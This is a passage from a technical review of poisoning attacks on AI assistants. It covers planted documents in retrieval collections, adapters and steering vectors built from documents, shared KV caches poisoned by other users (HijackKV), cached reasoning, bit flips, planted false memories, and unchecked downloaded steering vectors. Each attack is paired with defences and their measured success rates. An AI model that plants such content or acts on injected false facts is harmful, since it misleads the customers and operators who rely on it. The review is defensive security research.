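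At intermediate steering strengths, Lou and colleagues' models sometimes gave both answers, as in "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999", where 1999 was the passage's false date. Such a reply reveals the conflict. But Lou and colleagues identified these cases only by searching for both answers, and other mixed replies were confused, like the one about the Titanic. A separate check that triggers a fixed message would be more dependable.

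Flagging also has drawbacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents on sensitive subjects that contradicted its training, which avoided misreporting them but left the user without a summary. An assistant that raised a doubt about every updated policy would annoy customers, who would learn to ignore the warnings.

How often to flag depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a flag 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering is better than flagging when the assistant's probability of being right, a, exceeds c/(1 + c). At the illustrative accuracy of 0.89, answering is better unless a wrong answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. At 0.41, flagging is better even if the harm equals the benefit. Scoring a flag as 0 undervalues one that shows both answers, since the customer can often work out which is current.

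The shop knows which page is authoritative for its own return period, so its assistant can follow that page instead of staying neutral, and log any conflict for staff to review. A warning to the customer makes more sense when two sources disagree or an end date is missing. The assistant would then have to show the wording behind each answer, which a system that injected the policy as a cache or an adapter can do only if it also kept the page.

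## Keeping poisoned documents from becoming internal state

A shop's old 14-day page misleads its assistant by accident, but an attacker can also plant a false page in the collection the assistant searches, such as one that gives customers 90 days to return a kettle. Researchers have measured such poisoning many times for text retrieval, but no published study appears to have followed a planted document through an adapter, compressed-token or steering-vector pipeline to the final answer. The risk for internal injection therefore has to be inferred from how these pipelines convert documents and from a few related experiments.

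### Who can plant a document, and how few are needed

The attacker only needs to be able to add text to a source the search system collects from, and doesn't need access to the model or the search system itself. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can edit a public source such as Wikipedia. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) adds company wikis, third-party documents and web pages that rank well in search engines. Outsiders can't easily edit a shop's policy page, but they can write customer reviews and forum posts, and the assistant may search those too.

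Some attackers want the assistant to refuse to answer, and others want it to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. All the results below concern attacks with the second goal.

*TRIS* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, the first systematic attack of this kind, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Later attacks need only one. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on eight models, limiting the attacker to a single passage of at most 100 words. They kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows how often the reply contained the attacker's answer, as a percentage of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set.

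| Model | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34 | 60 |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against every attack. The most effective attack differed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so a model's result against one attack is weak evidence of how it would handle others. The scoring may also overstate how often attacks succeeded, because a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would still count as a success.

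*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted two passages among ten retrieved ones. Together they implied a false answer, though neither stated it. The attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much weaker Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two passages. The attacker could also question the assistant up to 25 times per target and adjust the passages based on the replies. Without those adjustments, success on Gemini fell to 50%.

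Success also depends on how much correct text competes with the planted text. In Lu, Li and colleagues' *ToxicRAG* (2026), one planted document per question succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, but for Natural Questions the system searched fewer than 130 genuine passages instead of the full 2.7 million. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested this directly. In their original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage per question. When they added many more correct passages, the success rates of seven attacks with GPT-4o-mini fell from 51–97% to 0–20%.

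A shop with a single returns page is in much the same position as the original collection. Repeating the 30-day rule in the help pages and delivery information would give the assistant more correct text to find, as long as someone updates every copy when the policy changes.

### How well defences work on pasted text

Both teams tested defences with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over seven attacks in the first study and five in the second.

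| Defence | Zhang, Xin and colleagues, several planted texts | Zhurekbay and colleagues, one planted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 74 |
| Reword the question before searching | 79 | 73 |
| Remove passages with high perplexity | 78 | Not tested |
| Tell the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG) | 50 | 36 |
| Have the model check passages against its own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 52 | 23 |
| Cluster the passages and remove suspicious ones (TrustRAG) | 4 | 55 |
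| Answer from separate groups of passages and vote (RobustRAG) | 27 | 14 |

The studies used different attacks and scoring, so small differences between their results mean little, but TrustRAG's result is too different to explain that way. Several planted texts about one question probably resemble one another and form a detectable cluster, which a single planted text cannot do. Clustering can also remove useful passages. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that defences of this kind reduced attack success only with a substantial loss of usefulness on questions that depend on retrieval.

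AstuteRAG, which checks passages against the model's own knowledge, cut the average attack success rate from 72% to 7% with GPT-5.2, but the rate was still 54% with Mistral-7B. This defence is a poor fit for the shop whichever model it uses. The model's own answer for the return period is "14 days", so the check could reject the genuine policy page along with the planted one.

### What might survive conversion

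Converting a document into internal state may weaken an attack or leave it intact, depending on the method. In Pustovit's test, a full cache gave the same outputs as pasted text, so a false passage should do as much harm from a cache as from the prompt. Lightly compressed tokens keep most of a passage's benefit, and there is no obvious reason why they would preserve true statements better than false ones. Generated adapters can also hold new facts, which could include false ones.

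Adapters trained separately on each document may be harder to exploit, since they conveyed so little of the recent news. Irrelevant passages did not harm them, but a planted passage might, because it is written to support a particular wrong answer. A steering vector would probably lose "90 days" altogether, but a planted review might still bias the assistant towards one brand of kettle.

These are inferences, and attack success rates measured on text pasted into the prompt may not hold when documents are injected into the model's internals. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks worked only when the system skipped its usual preparation of documents, such as splitting them into chunks. Training an adapter can change a document much more, because the system first rewrites it. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes a version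 that rewrites each document several times. The rewriting might remove wording that the attack depends on, or it might turn one false sentence into a dozen training examples.

The closest measured case involves a user's messages instead of a retrieved document. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that updates a small adapter after each message, so that the model predicts that user's text better, and keeps the adapter until the session ends. The attacker, who can only send messages, moves gradually towards a harmful request over eleven turns and makes it in the twelfth. The researchers sent the same messages to a copy of the model that did not update, so any difference came from the updating.

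With updates on, the four models complied with the final request 13 percentage points more often on average. When the researchers sampled ten replies to each request and counted it as a success if any reply complied, the average difference was 22 points, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20% to 51%. Most of the increase disappeared when the adapter learned from other text while the model still answered the hostile messages, so most of the added risk came from the text that went into the weights. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, though, and the results might differ for a false return period.

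### Which defences still work after conversion

Documents have to be screened before they are converted into an adapter, because a filter on the prompt can't inspect them afterwards. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, a safety filter that screened each incoming message flagged every attack before the final request.

That result is encouraging for openly hostile text, but a page with a false "90 days" return period contains nothing offensive or dangerous. A filter can detect the false figure only by comparing it with a trustworthy source. The shop could let the system convert a page that mentions return periods only if it matches the official policy.

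**Comparing passages** also needs the text. In text retrieval, the system compares the passages that a search returns for one question. A system that converts pages as they arrive has no question to search with, so it would have to search the collection for pages on the same subject and compare the new page with those. It would also have to repeat the check, because the page that exposes a false one may arrive a month later.

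The stored numbers are a poor substitute for the text when checking whether documents agree. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters for different documents are more alike than separately trained ones, so a high similarity between two generated adapters doesn't show that their documents agree. Nobody has tested whether a disagreement such as 30 days versus 90 leaves a recognisable difference between the adapters.

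**Filtering by perplexity** is impossible on the stored state alone. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity filter screens documents by how well a model predicts their tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.25, the text has a perplexity of 4. The filter can't check a compressed vector or an adapter, because neither contains the original tokens. Losing it matters little, since it barely changed attack success even on text pasted into the prompt.

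*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a different check for adapters. It compares the model's perplexity on a private set of harmful texts before and after a weight update, and flags the update if those texts become much more probable. This caught the paper's own basic attacks, but when Feng and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B, it missed every successful attack. A false return period would probably not change the probability of harmful texts, so the check would miss that too.

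**Isolating documents** is still possible after they have been converted into caches or adapters. The system attaches one cache or adapter at a time, generates an answer with each, and takes a vote. Each document needs its own cache or adapter, so a system that adds or merges its adapters together can't use this method. The computation also grows with the number of documents, since five documents require five answers.

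*InceptionRAG* includes a defence of this kind for pasted text. Answering from each document separately reduced the attack's success because the model never saw the two planted passages together. It also markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. A vote also fails if the planted documents outnumber the genuine ones. For example, if the search returns the policy page and two false pages, the customer gets the wrong answer of 90 days.

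A weaker form of isolation restricts attention inside the model, which *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes as a defence for text retrieval. Computing each document's cache separately has a similar effect, because no document's tokens attend to another document. But the question's tokens still attend to all the caches at once, so the model could combine two planted passages at that point.

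A system that makes its adapters on demand avoids much of this trouble because it can search the text, run every text-based defence on the results and convert only the passages that pass. However, it loses the time saved by converting passages in advance.

### Detectors that read activations

Some newer detectors look at what happens inside a model while it reads or answers. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) built one of these, *RevPRAG*, which checks the answering model just before it replies. They recorded activations at the prompt's last token, across all layers, for answers known to be correct or poisoned. They then trained a small network to place activations of the same kind close together. RevPRAG gives a new answer the label of the nearest known example.

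On five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama2-13B, the detector caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones. At those rates, most flags would be false alarms in a service with few attacks. If 100 of 100,000 answers were poisoned, the detector would flag 98 of them and 999 correct ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right.

RevPRAG could in principle run after any kind of conversion, because the last token has activations whether the document is in the prompt, a cache or an adapter. Tan and colleagues tested it only on pasted text. An adapter may change the activations differently than pasted text does, so the detector would need new examples from the injected system. It might also mistake any conflict between the source and the model's parametric knowledge for poisoning, in which case it would flag the shop's genuine 30-day answer.

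*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works earlier, on the search results. It uses the activations of a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. The detector decides from these activations whether the retrieved text contains poison and which chunks are responsible, and those chunks are then replaced. It caught more than 85% of poisoned cases with very few false alarms and reduced attack success by 89% on average. The detector needs the passage in readable form, but a system with stored caches could still use it by keeping the text, checking the text first and loading only the caches of passages that pass.

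Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, built detectors for documents designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. A simple classifier, or probe, takes the model's activations, averaged over the tokens, as input. They report its performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If two poisoned documents score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the poisoned document scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

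The best probes reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99 on six models. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a working system would raise, because that depends on the score at which the system starts to flag documents.

A probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54 after both models' activations were reduced to their main directions of variation. Fitting a rotation to align one model's activations with the other's raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the second model itself. Anyone who switches models would therefore have to retrain the probe or fit such a rotation.

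This kind of probe would suit internal injection well, because a system that makes a cache or generates an adapter already has to run the document through a model. The system could check the activations during that pass and refuse to store the result if the probe flags the document. Nobody has reported trying this. The probes learned to recognise attempts to plant a memory, which contain instructions to the assistant, so they might miss a plain false statement about return periods.

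### When the document is gone but its effect remains

If the shop finds and deletes the 90-day page, the assistant may keep using what it made from the page. Pulipaka and colleagues measured a version of this problem with memories stored as text. The attacker could not access the memory or later conversations, and controlled only a document that the assistant read once. When the false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%.

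The researchers then started new conversations without the document. When the assistant worked on a task related to the false memory, the system retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, and the six models acted on a retrieved memory 60% to 89% of the time. Instructions not to store memories from outside documents helped some models but were fragile. One version cut the rate of successful storage on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it back to 64.6%.

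A false memory in a steering vector or an adapter would be much harder to find than one stored as text, which a user can read and delete. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter a hidden response to a trigger, though it studied adapters that people share online rather than ones made from retrieved documents.

The effect of deleting a page depends on how the system finds its stored items. If an ordinary text search selects the adapters, removing the page from the search index should stop the system from attaching that page's adapter, even if the file still exists. A steering vector has its own key, so its gate would still open for questions about returns. A merged adapter is worse because the false page's contribution stays active whenever the system attaches the adapter for any of the other pages. Merging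 is tempting for large collections because, as Yang and colleagues note, storing one adapter per document can become unsustainable.

Deleting a page therefore has to include everything made from it: caches, vectors, adapters, and the rewritten copies and questions used for training. The system can do this only if each item records which document version it came from. It also has to rebuild any merged adapter from the remaining pages. The shop can then check the deletion by asking the assistant about return periods in several ways. If "90 days" still appears, a copy probably remains, but a few correct answers wouldn't prove that every copy was gone.

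## Protecting cached states that are reused

A system that stores caches remains vulnerable even if it checks every page before conversion. A passage's keys and values depend on the text that preceded it when the model computed them. If the system later loads those keys and values for a customer who supplied only the passage, the earlier text can affect that customer's answer without appearing in the prompt.

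### The same words, a different stored state

Suppose two prompts contain the sentence "Returns accepted within 30 days", which follows a shop's page on Christmas gifts in one prompt and its page on electrical goods in the other. Both pages are genuine, and no attacker is involved.

A token's keys and values in the first layer depend only on the token and its position, so they are the same in both prompts once the positions match. Attention in that layer then adds information from earlier tokens to the residual stream. Say the state at "30" starts as (1, 0), and attention adds (0, 0.2) after the Christmas page and (0, 0.5) after the electrical one. The second layer computes its keys and values from (1, 0.2) in one prompt and (1, 0.5) in the other, and the difference carries into later layers. *KVFocus* (2026) puts this formally: after the positions are aligned, stored and freshly computed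 states match at the first layer and can first differ at the second.

In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put various texts in front of a passage and compared its cached keys and values with those of the same passage on its own. The keys typically differed by about 50% and the values by about 25%. When the researchers instead added random noise to a cache, a 20% change was enough to alter the model's output.

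In the harmless case, the assistant would probably still answer "30 days" from either state. But a customer asking about a kettle might get an odd remark about gift receipts, and an engineer who checked the prompt would find no mention of gifts.

### Two ways to reuse a cache

**Prefix reuse** loads a stored state only if the new prompt begins in exactly the same way as the old one. The system divides the prompt into blocks, which hold 16 tokens by default in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It looks up each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule, where H is the hash function:

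h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Because each hash includes the one before it, changing a word changes the hashes of its block and every later block. The returns sentence after the Christmas page therefore has a different hash from the same sentence after the electrical page, so the system never reuses the cached state of one for the other. When the hashes match, the cached state is the same one the model would have computed, which is consistent with the identical outputs in Pustovit's test.

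Prompts built from retrieved passages seldom begin identically, however. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) notes that n passages can appear in n! orders, so five passages have 120. If two customers' searches return the same five pages in different orders, prefix reuse may apply only to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start. *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend* (2026), a post by the developers of the caching program LMCache, describes the same problem in agents. Documents move, drop out and return during an agent's conversation, and each change makes the cache useless for everything after it.

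**Position-independent reuse** looks up a passage by its own words, wherever it appears. The system adjusts the stored keys to the new position and loads them. LMCache's *CacheBlend best paper ACM EuroSys25* (2025) describes a test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model began its answers three times sooner with this kind of reuse than with prefix reuse.

Reusing a passage's stored state lowers accuracy because the state reflects the passage's old surroundings instead of the new prompt. *CacheBlend* (2024), the method behind LMCache's test, recovers some of that accuracy by recomputing some of the tokens. According to *SIFT* (2026), it recomputes about 20% of them, choosing those whose stored states differ most from fresh ones in the network's early layers. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues measured 73% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B with no reuse. Accuracy fell to 58% when 30% of the context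 came from stored states, and rose to 68% when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of those states.

The security of a system that reuses cached states depends on who supplied the text before the passage when the model first processed it. An operator can run each passage through the model separately in advance, as in LMCache's 2025 test, or the system can keep what it computed for the first request that contained the passage. LMCache describes this second, more flexible approach for agents, where any continuous stretch of earlier tokens can be reused later. If different customers share a store of these states, one customer's text can affect the state that another receives.

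### An attack without access to the cache

HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, exploits this sharing. The attacker is an ordinary user of a service that shares position-independent caches between customers, and can't read or change the store, the model, the shop's documents or anyone else's prompt.

The attacker sends a message containing their own text followed by a passage that other customers are likely to need, such as the returns page. The attacker's text alters the state that the system computes and stores for that passage. When a victim's prompt later contains the same page, the system finds a match and loads the altered state. Unlike the planted documents described earlier, this attack puts no hostile text in the victim's prompt, so a filter that screens the prompt cannot detect it.

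Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 200 questions from each of four question sets, with a wrong answer chosen in advance for each question. They report an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt, which, according to their results table, counts any change in the model's answer. The model gave the chosen wrong answer in about 90% of cases.

They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the one the attacker chose. Its columns compare a system that recomputes nothing with three ways of choosing which tokens to recompute, including EPIC, which recomputes the first few tokens of each stored chunk.

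| Condition | No recomputation | Random tokens | EPIC | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: altered states fill 30% of the context, and the system recomputes 10% of them | 100 | 94 | 85 | 89 |
| Altered states fill only 10% of the context | 81 | 61 | 53 | 71 |
| The system recomputes 50% of the altered states | n/a | 31 | 49 | 38 |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text come before the question | 48 | 46 | 48 | 46 |

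Zhang and colleagues describe the second row as a 10% hit rate, meaning that 10% of one victim's context came from the altered cache, not that 10% of customers were affected. In the third row, recomputing half of the reused tokens helped, but the attack still worked in an average of 39% of cases.

In these tests the attacker had an exact copy of the target model to prepare with. Attacks prepared on Llama-3.1-8B produced the attacker's chosen answer much less often when used against other models, in 35% to 38% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B and 9% to 14% on Qwen3-4B. The answers still changed in most cases, so an attacker who only wanted the assistant to be wrong would need less knowledge of the model.

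In one of their comparisons, ordinary false text in plain language, placed before the passage, led to the chosen wrong answer in 23.5% of cases. A shop's outdated 14-day page could plausibly leave the same kind of trace in the current page's state by accident, if both pages appeared in the first request.

The attack has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues tested it offline, not on a live service, and they assumed in their main experiments that the attacker's version would get into the store. It may not get in if the store already holds a clean state for the passage. Popular passages are the most likely to have one, so the researchers expect the attack to work best on text that is shared only moderately often. For the shop, the risk may be highest just after it edits the returns page, because no state exists yet for the new wording. The shop could avoid this by computing the new state itself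 before customers can ask about the page.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the attack applies less to retrieval systems that encode each passage independently. Most of the document caches described earlier work that way. The danger is greater for systems that build their caches from customers' requests, including services that cache agents' long conversations.

### Influence from reasoning that the system has discarded

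Some systems cache the states from a model's earlier reasoning and reload them when a similar question comes up. Zhu, Jung and Szyller showed in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (October 2026) that these states can carry the influence of text the system has discarded.

The attacker uses only the normal chat interface. The conversation leads the model through misleading reasoning and then to a second response that looks harmless. The system deletes the reasoning but stores the keys and values of the second response. The model computed them with the reasoning in its context, so they still depend on it.

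Zhu and colleagues isolated this effect by making two caches of the same response text, one computed after the misleading reasoning and the other without it. On all three models and all three question sets, the first cache led to the attacker's answer more often than the second. The attack's success rate reached 79% when the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. When the system instead searched its store for past reasoning related to a new question, the attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases. The store in that test consisted of the attacker's entries, so the attack might succeed less often against a real store with many legitimate entries.

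A text classifier that screened the stored responses flagged only 1% of them. This low rate is unsurprising because the classifier is designed to detect hostile text and, like the filters described earlier, is likely to miss a plain wrong answer. Even comparing the responses with a trusted source could not have revealed the additional influence of the deleted reasoning, which is absent from the text. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

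### Attackers who can alter the stored numbers

Other studies assume a much more powerful attacker. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) assume the attacker can read and overwrite the cache directly, in storage or while it moves between pieces of hardware. They asked Qwen3 models to explain how to make espresso and, partway through the answer, replaced part of the cache with states from an explanation of how stars evolve. The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 configurations. All 64 had overwritten every layer, and overwriting only a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Some other runs collapsed into repetition. The experiment shows that such a swap can work, but because it used only one pair of topics, it gives little evidence of how reliably an attacker could insert a particular false fact.

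A hardware fault can change cached states even if the attacker has no write access to the cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, consider an attacker who rents time on the same graphics card as the victim's service and disturbs the card's memory until one bit flips. They simulated the flips in software and assumed that the attacker could choose which bit of a number to flip, but not which number. The damaged block belonged to a shared system prompt, so every request that reuses that prompt's cache reads the same damaged copy.

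One flip rarely harmed any given answer. On trivia questions, it changed 0.5% of the answers that had been correct, and 59% of those changed answers were wrong. On programming tasks, it changed 13%, but only 2.3% of the changed programs failed. Flips did the most harm on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, where they made 3.8% of correct answers wrong. Unlike with HijackKV, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. But the attack is hard to notice because the errors look like the model's ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura advise operators to check the cached blocks rather than rely on monitoring outputs.

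### What each defence verifies

These attacks need different defences because some alter a good state after the model has computed it, while others make the model compute a bad one. In the last column of the table, only the entry for recomputation comes from an experiment, and the others follow from how the defences work.

| Defence | What it establishes | Effect on an attack like HijackKV |
|---|---|---|
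| Encoding passages in isolation | No customer's text came before the passage | Blocks it |
| Separating customers | The state came from someone allowed to share it | Blocks it if the attacker and victim have separate caches |
| Fuller recomputation | The recomputed tokens reflect the current prompt | Weakens it |
| Signed manifest | The state has not changed since someone signed it | None |
| KVMARK watermark | The state carries the mark of a sender with the secret key | None |

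**Encoding in isolation.** Before serving any customers, the operator runs each page through the model with only the system prompt before it. This blocks the method HijackKV uses, but if a page contains false information, its cached state will too.

*CacheClip* (2025) reports that isolation lowers quality in two ways. First, passages can't attend to one another, which hurts when an answer needs facts from several of them. Second, transformers pay disproportionate attention to the opening tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Joining separately encoded passages repeats this effect at the start of each one, a pattern the model did not see in training. Recomputing some tokens for the current question recovers part of the lost quality. The system should then discard the recomputed states, because reusing them for other customers would bring back the problem that isolation was meant to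 prevent.

A service can prevent one group of customers from reusing another's cached states by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the hash of the first block. Groups with different salts then get different hashes for the same words. vLLM supports salts but doesn't use them by default.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that the separation can be lost when several machines share a store. They examined three programs that connect vLLM to such stores, and none passed on the salt or the name of the adapter in use. The store could therefore return a state computed for another customer or with different weights.

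This causes errors even without an attacker. In one test, two adapters labelled reviews according to opposite rules. When the store gave one adapter states computed with the other, that adapter's accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. A shop that used both cached pages and adapters could get wrong answers in the same way. The missing salt also let an attacker who timed responses tell which of 100 candidate prompts a victim had used, with 93% accuracy.

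Song and colleagues propose two rules for the lookup key, where x is the text and c₁ and c₂ are two configurations:

if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

if c₁ and c₂ may not share, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

A configuration includes the adapter, the version and numerical precision of the weights, the cache format and the salt. Adding these to the cache key changed the time to load a cache by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. This requires more storage, because each configuration needs its own copy of the cached state for the same text.

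The text in front of the passage is not one of the listed items. Including it would satisfy the first rule and stop HijackKV, but it would turn the system back into prefix reuse. Separation therefore has to keep attackers and victims apart, and it is easy to separate the wrong groups. A hosting company may treat the whole shop as one customer with one salt, in which case the shop's thousands of shoppers, including any attacker, would share a cache. A separate salt for each shopper would prevent this, but the system would have to compute the same text again for each of them.

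**Fuller recomputation.** Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of recomputing more of the reused states. One combined the rules of EPIC and CacheBlend, and the other chose the tokens that the victim's question attended to most. Each cell gives the attack's success rate and the amount of computation relative to the least demanding setting.

| Share recomputed | Combined rules | Tokens the question attends to |
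|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% (1.00×) | 49.5% (1.15×) |
| 40% | 54.5% (1.84×) | 35.5% (2.06×) |
| 60% | 29.0% (2.63×) | 22.5% (2.97×) |
| 80% | 11.5% (3.53×) | 13.0% (4.02×) |

Using attention to choose which tokens to recompute is clearly better when the share recomputed is low, and it adds little overhead. But even when 80% of tokens are recomputed, which gives up most of the savings from reuse, more than one attack in ten succeeds. An attacker who expects recomputation can prepare for it, which raised success by up to 19% in tests. Deleting half of the cache with two existing defences still left the success rate at 79%.

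They also suggest refusing to reuse a cached state that differs too much from a freshly computed one. They did not test this rule, and the right threshold may be hard to find, since reusing even an untampered state changes the keys by about half.

The simplest way to detect later changes to a cached block is with a digest, a hash of the stored numbers. Yamamoto and Matsuura proposed one in an earlier paper, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026). The system computes a digest when it stores a block and again whenever a request uses the block. If the two differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the text. This catches accidental and induced bit flips, but it would not stop someone who can overwrite both the block and its digest.

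A signature closes that gap by requiring a secret key. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built a signed manifest for teams of AI agents that send each other whole caches instead of written messages. The manifest lists the cache's sender, session, model, accompanying text and shape, and a digest of its contents. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code (an HMAC) from the manifest, and the receiver recomputes the code before using the cache. In their tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

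After rejecting a cache, the system needs a fallback. With unaltered caches, the team answered 47% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly. When an attacker had altered a cache, the team scored 45% if the receiver ignored it and 46% if the receiver used the sender's written message instead.

Brito and Baquero state that their check does not cover a sender who signs a bad cache. In a HijackKV attack, the shop's own server computes the altered state during normal operation. If the server signs whatever it stores, the altered state gets a valid signature. Checking that signature confirms that the numbers have not changed since the server signed them, but does not test the text that shaped them.

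Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a check of all the text that contributed to a cache, including prompts and intermediate reasoning, before the cache is stored. This takes more computation than screening only the final response, and it has the same weaknesses as the filter it uses.

*KVGuard* (2026) ensures that the system writes each cache entry before anything reads it, which catches software faults but not hostile content. VEILKV, a design in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), encrypts caches and ties each one to its model, preceding tokens and sharing policy. It also ties the private portions of a cache to their owner. Its prototype only simulates the special hardware that would protect the encryption keys.

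**The KVMARK watermark.** Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, hide a faint pattern inside the cache itself. A secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, along with a sequence of plus and minus signs σ. The sender changes each selected number v to

v + ασ

where α is small. The receiver, who knows the signs, multiplies each number by its sign and averages the results. Suppose α is 0.3, the signs are +, −, +, − and the original numbers are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0. The marked numbers are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and multiplying by the signs gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with an average of 0.25. The unmarked numbers would have averaged −0.05. The real system rescales this average into a score and accepts any cache that scores above 0.01.

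The mark identifies the sender well. Across 1,500 transfers between agents, the lowest score with the right key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. When the researchers also tied the key to the current question, only 1 of 500 caches copied from an earlier question passed, compared with all 500 before this change.

Beheshti and Xu also report that KVMARK detected every altered cache, but by "detected" they mean that the mark was still readable. A cache passes if its score is above 0.01, and every altered cache they list scored higher than that, so the receiver would have accepted them all. One attack cut the team's accuracy on mathematics problems from 92.4% to 1.0%, and the altered cache still scored 0.036.

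A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because some harmful changes score as high as harmless ones. Mildly disturbing the values reduced accuracy to zero, but the average score was 0.291, the same as the lowest score of an untouched cache. Another attack reduced accuracy to 1.4% and scored 0.302, higher than the 0.296 for compressing the numbers to 8 bits, which did no harm.

Scores for individual layers are more informative. After an attack on layers 19 to 35, the average score at layer 24 fell from 0.363 to 0.329, and all 17 attacked layers showed a clear drop. However, Beheshti and Xu found these drops by comparing the same 500 caches before and after the attack. A receiver has only the cache that arrived, so it would have to compare the scores with typical values from earlier transfers. The researchers did not measure how well that works.

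KVMARK is also slow in its current form. Marking a 14-token cache took 224 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. Both times grow in proportion to the cache's length, so a 375-token returns page would need about six seconds to mark and four to check. Faster code could reduce these times considerably. The mark also depends on each token's position, and Beheshti and Xu warn that dropping tokens to save memory causes false alarms.

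For pages that the shop controls, combining isolation with a signature protects against more than either does alone. The shop's indexing process would encode the returns page separately, sign the result and be the only program allowed to write to the shared store. Customers' messages would stay in separate prefix caches. The shop would also have to rebuild the store whenever it updated the model. Song and colleagues found that when new weights replaced old ones under the same name, the store kept serving states from the old version, and one small model's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

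## Checking steering vectors supplied by others

An organization that encodes and signs its own caches knows where they came from, but it may know much less about its steering vectors, because people already publish these for others to download. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, calls them control vectors. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server* lists options to load a control vector from a file, set its strength and choose the layers it acts on. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes ready-made vectors for several well-known models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Other people share contrastive datasets, the paired texts from which a user can compute a vector. Far fewer people share vectors than share whole models.

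The software that loads these files does little to check them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight steering libraries, including llama.cpp's control vectors. None verified a signature or hash. Four could run code hidden in a file while loading it, and none limited how strongly a vector could push the model.

Vectors supplied by others can also fail because of honest mistakes. jukofyork, who shares vectors for creative writing, once released files with a default strength of 0.5 instead of the intended 1.0. The page that describes this error also warns that versions of llama.cpp from before late June 2024 could load the first of several vectors and silently ignore the rest.

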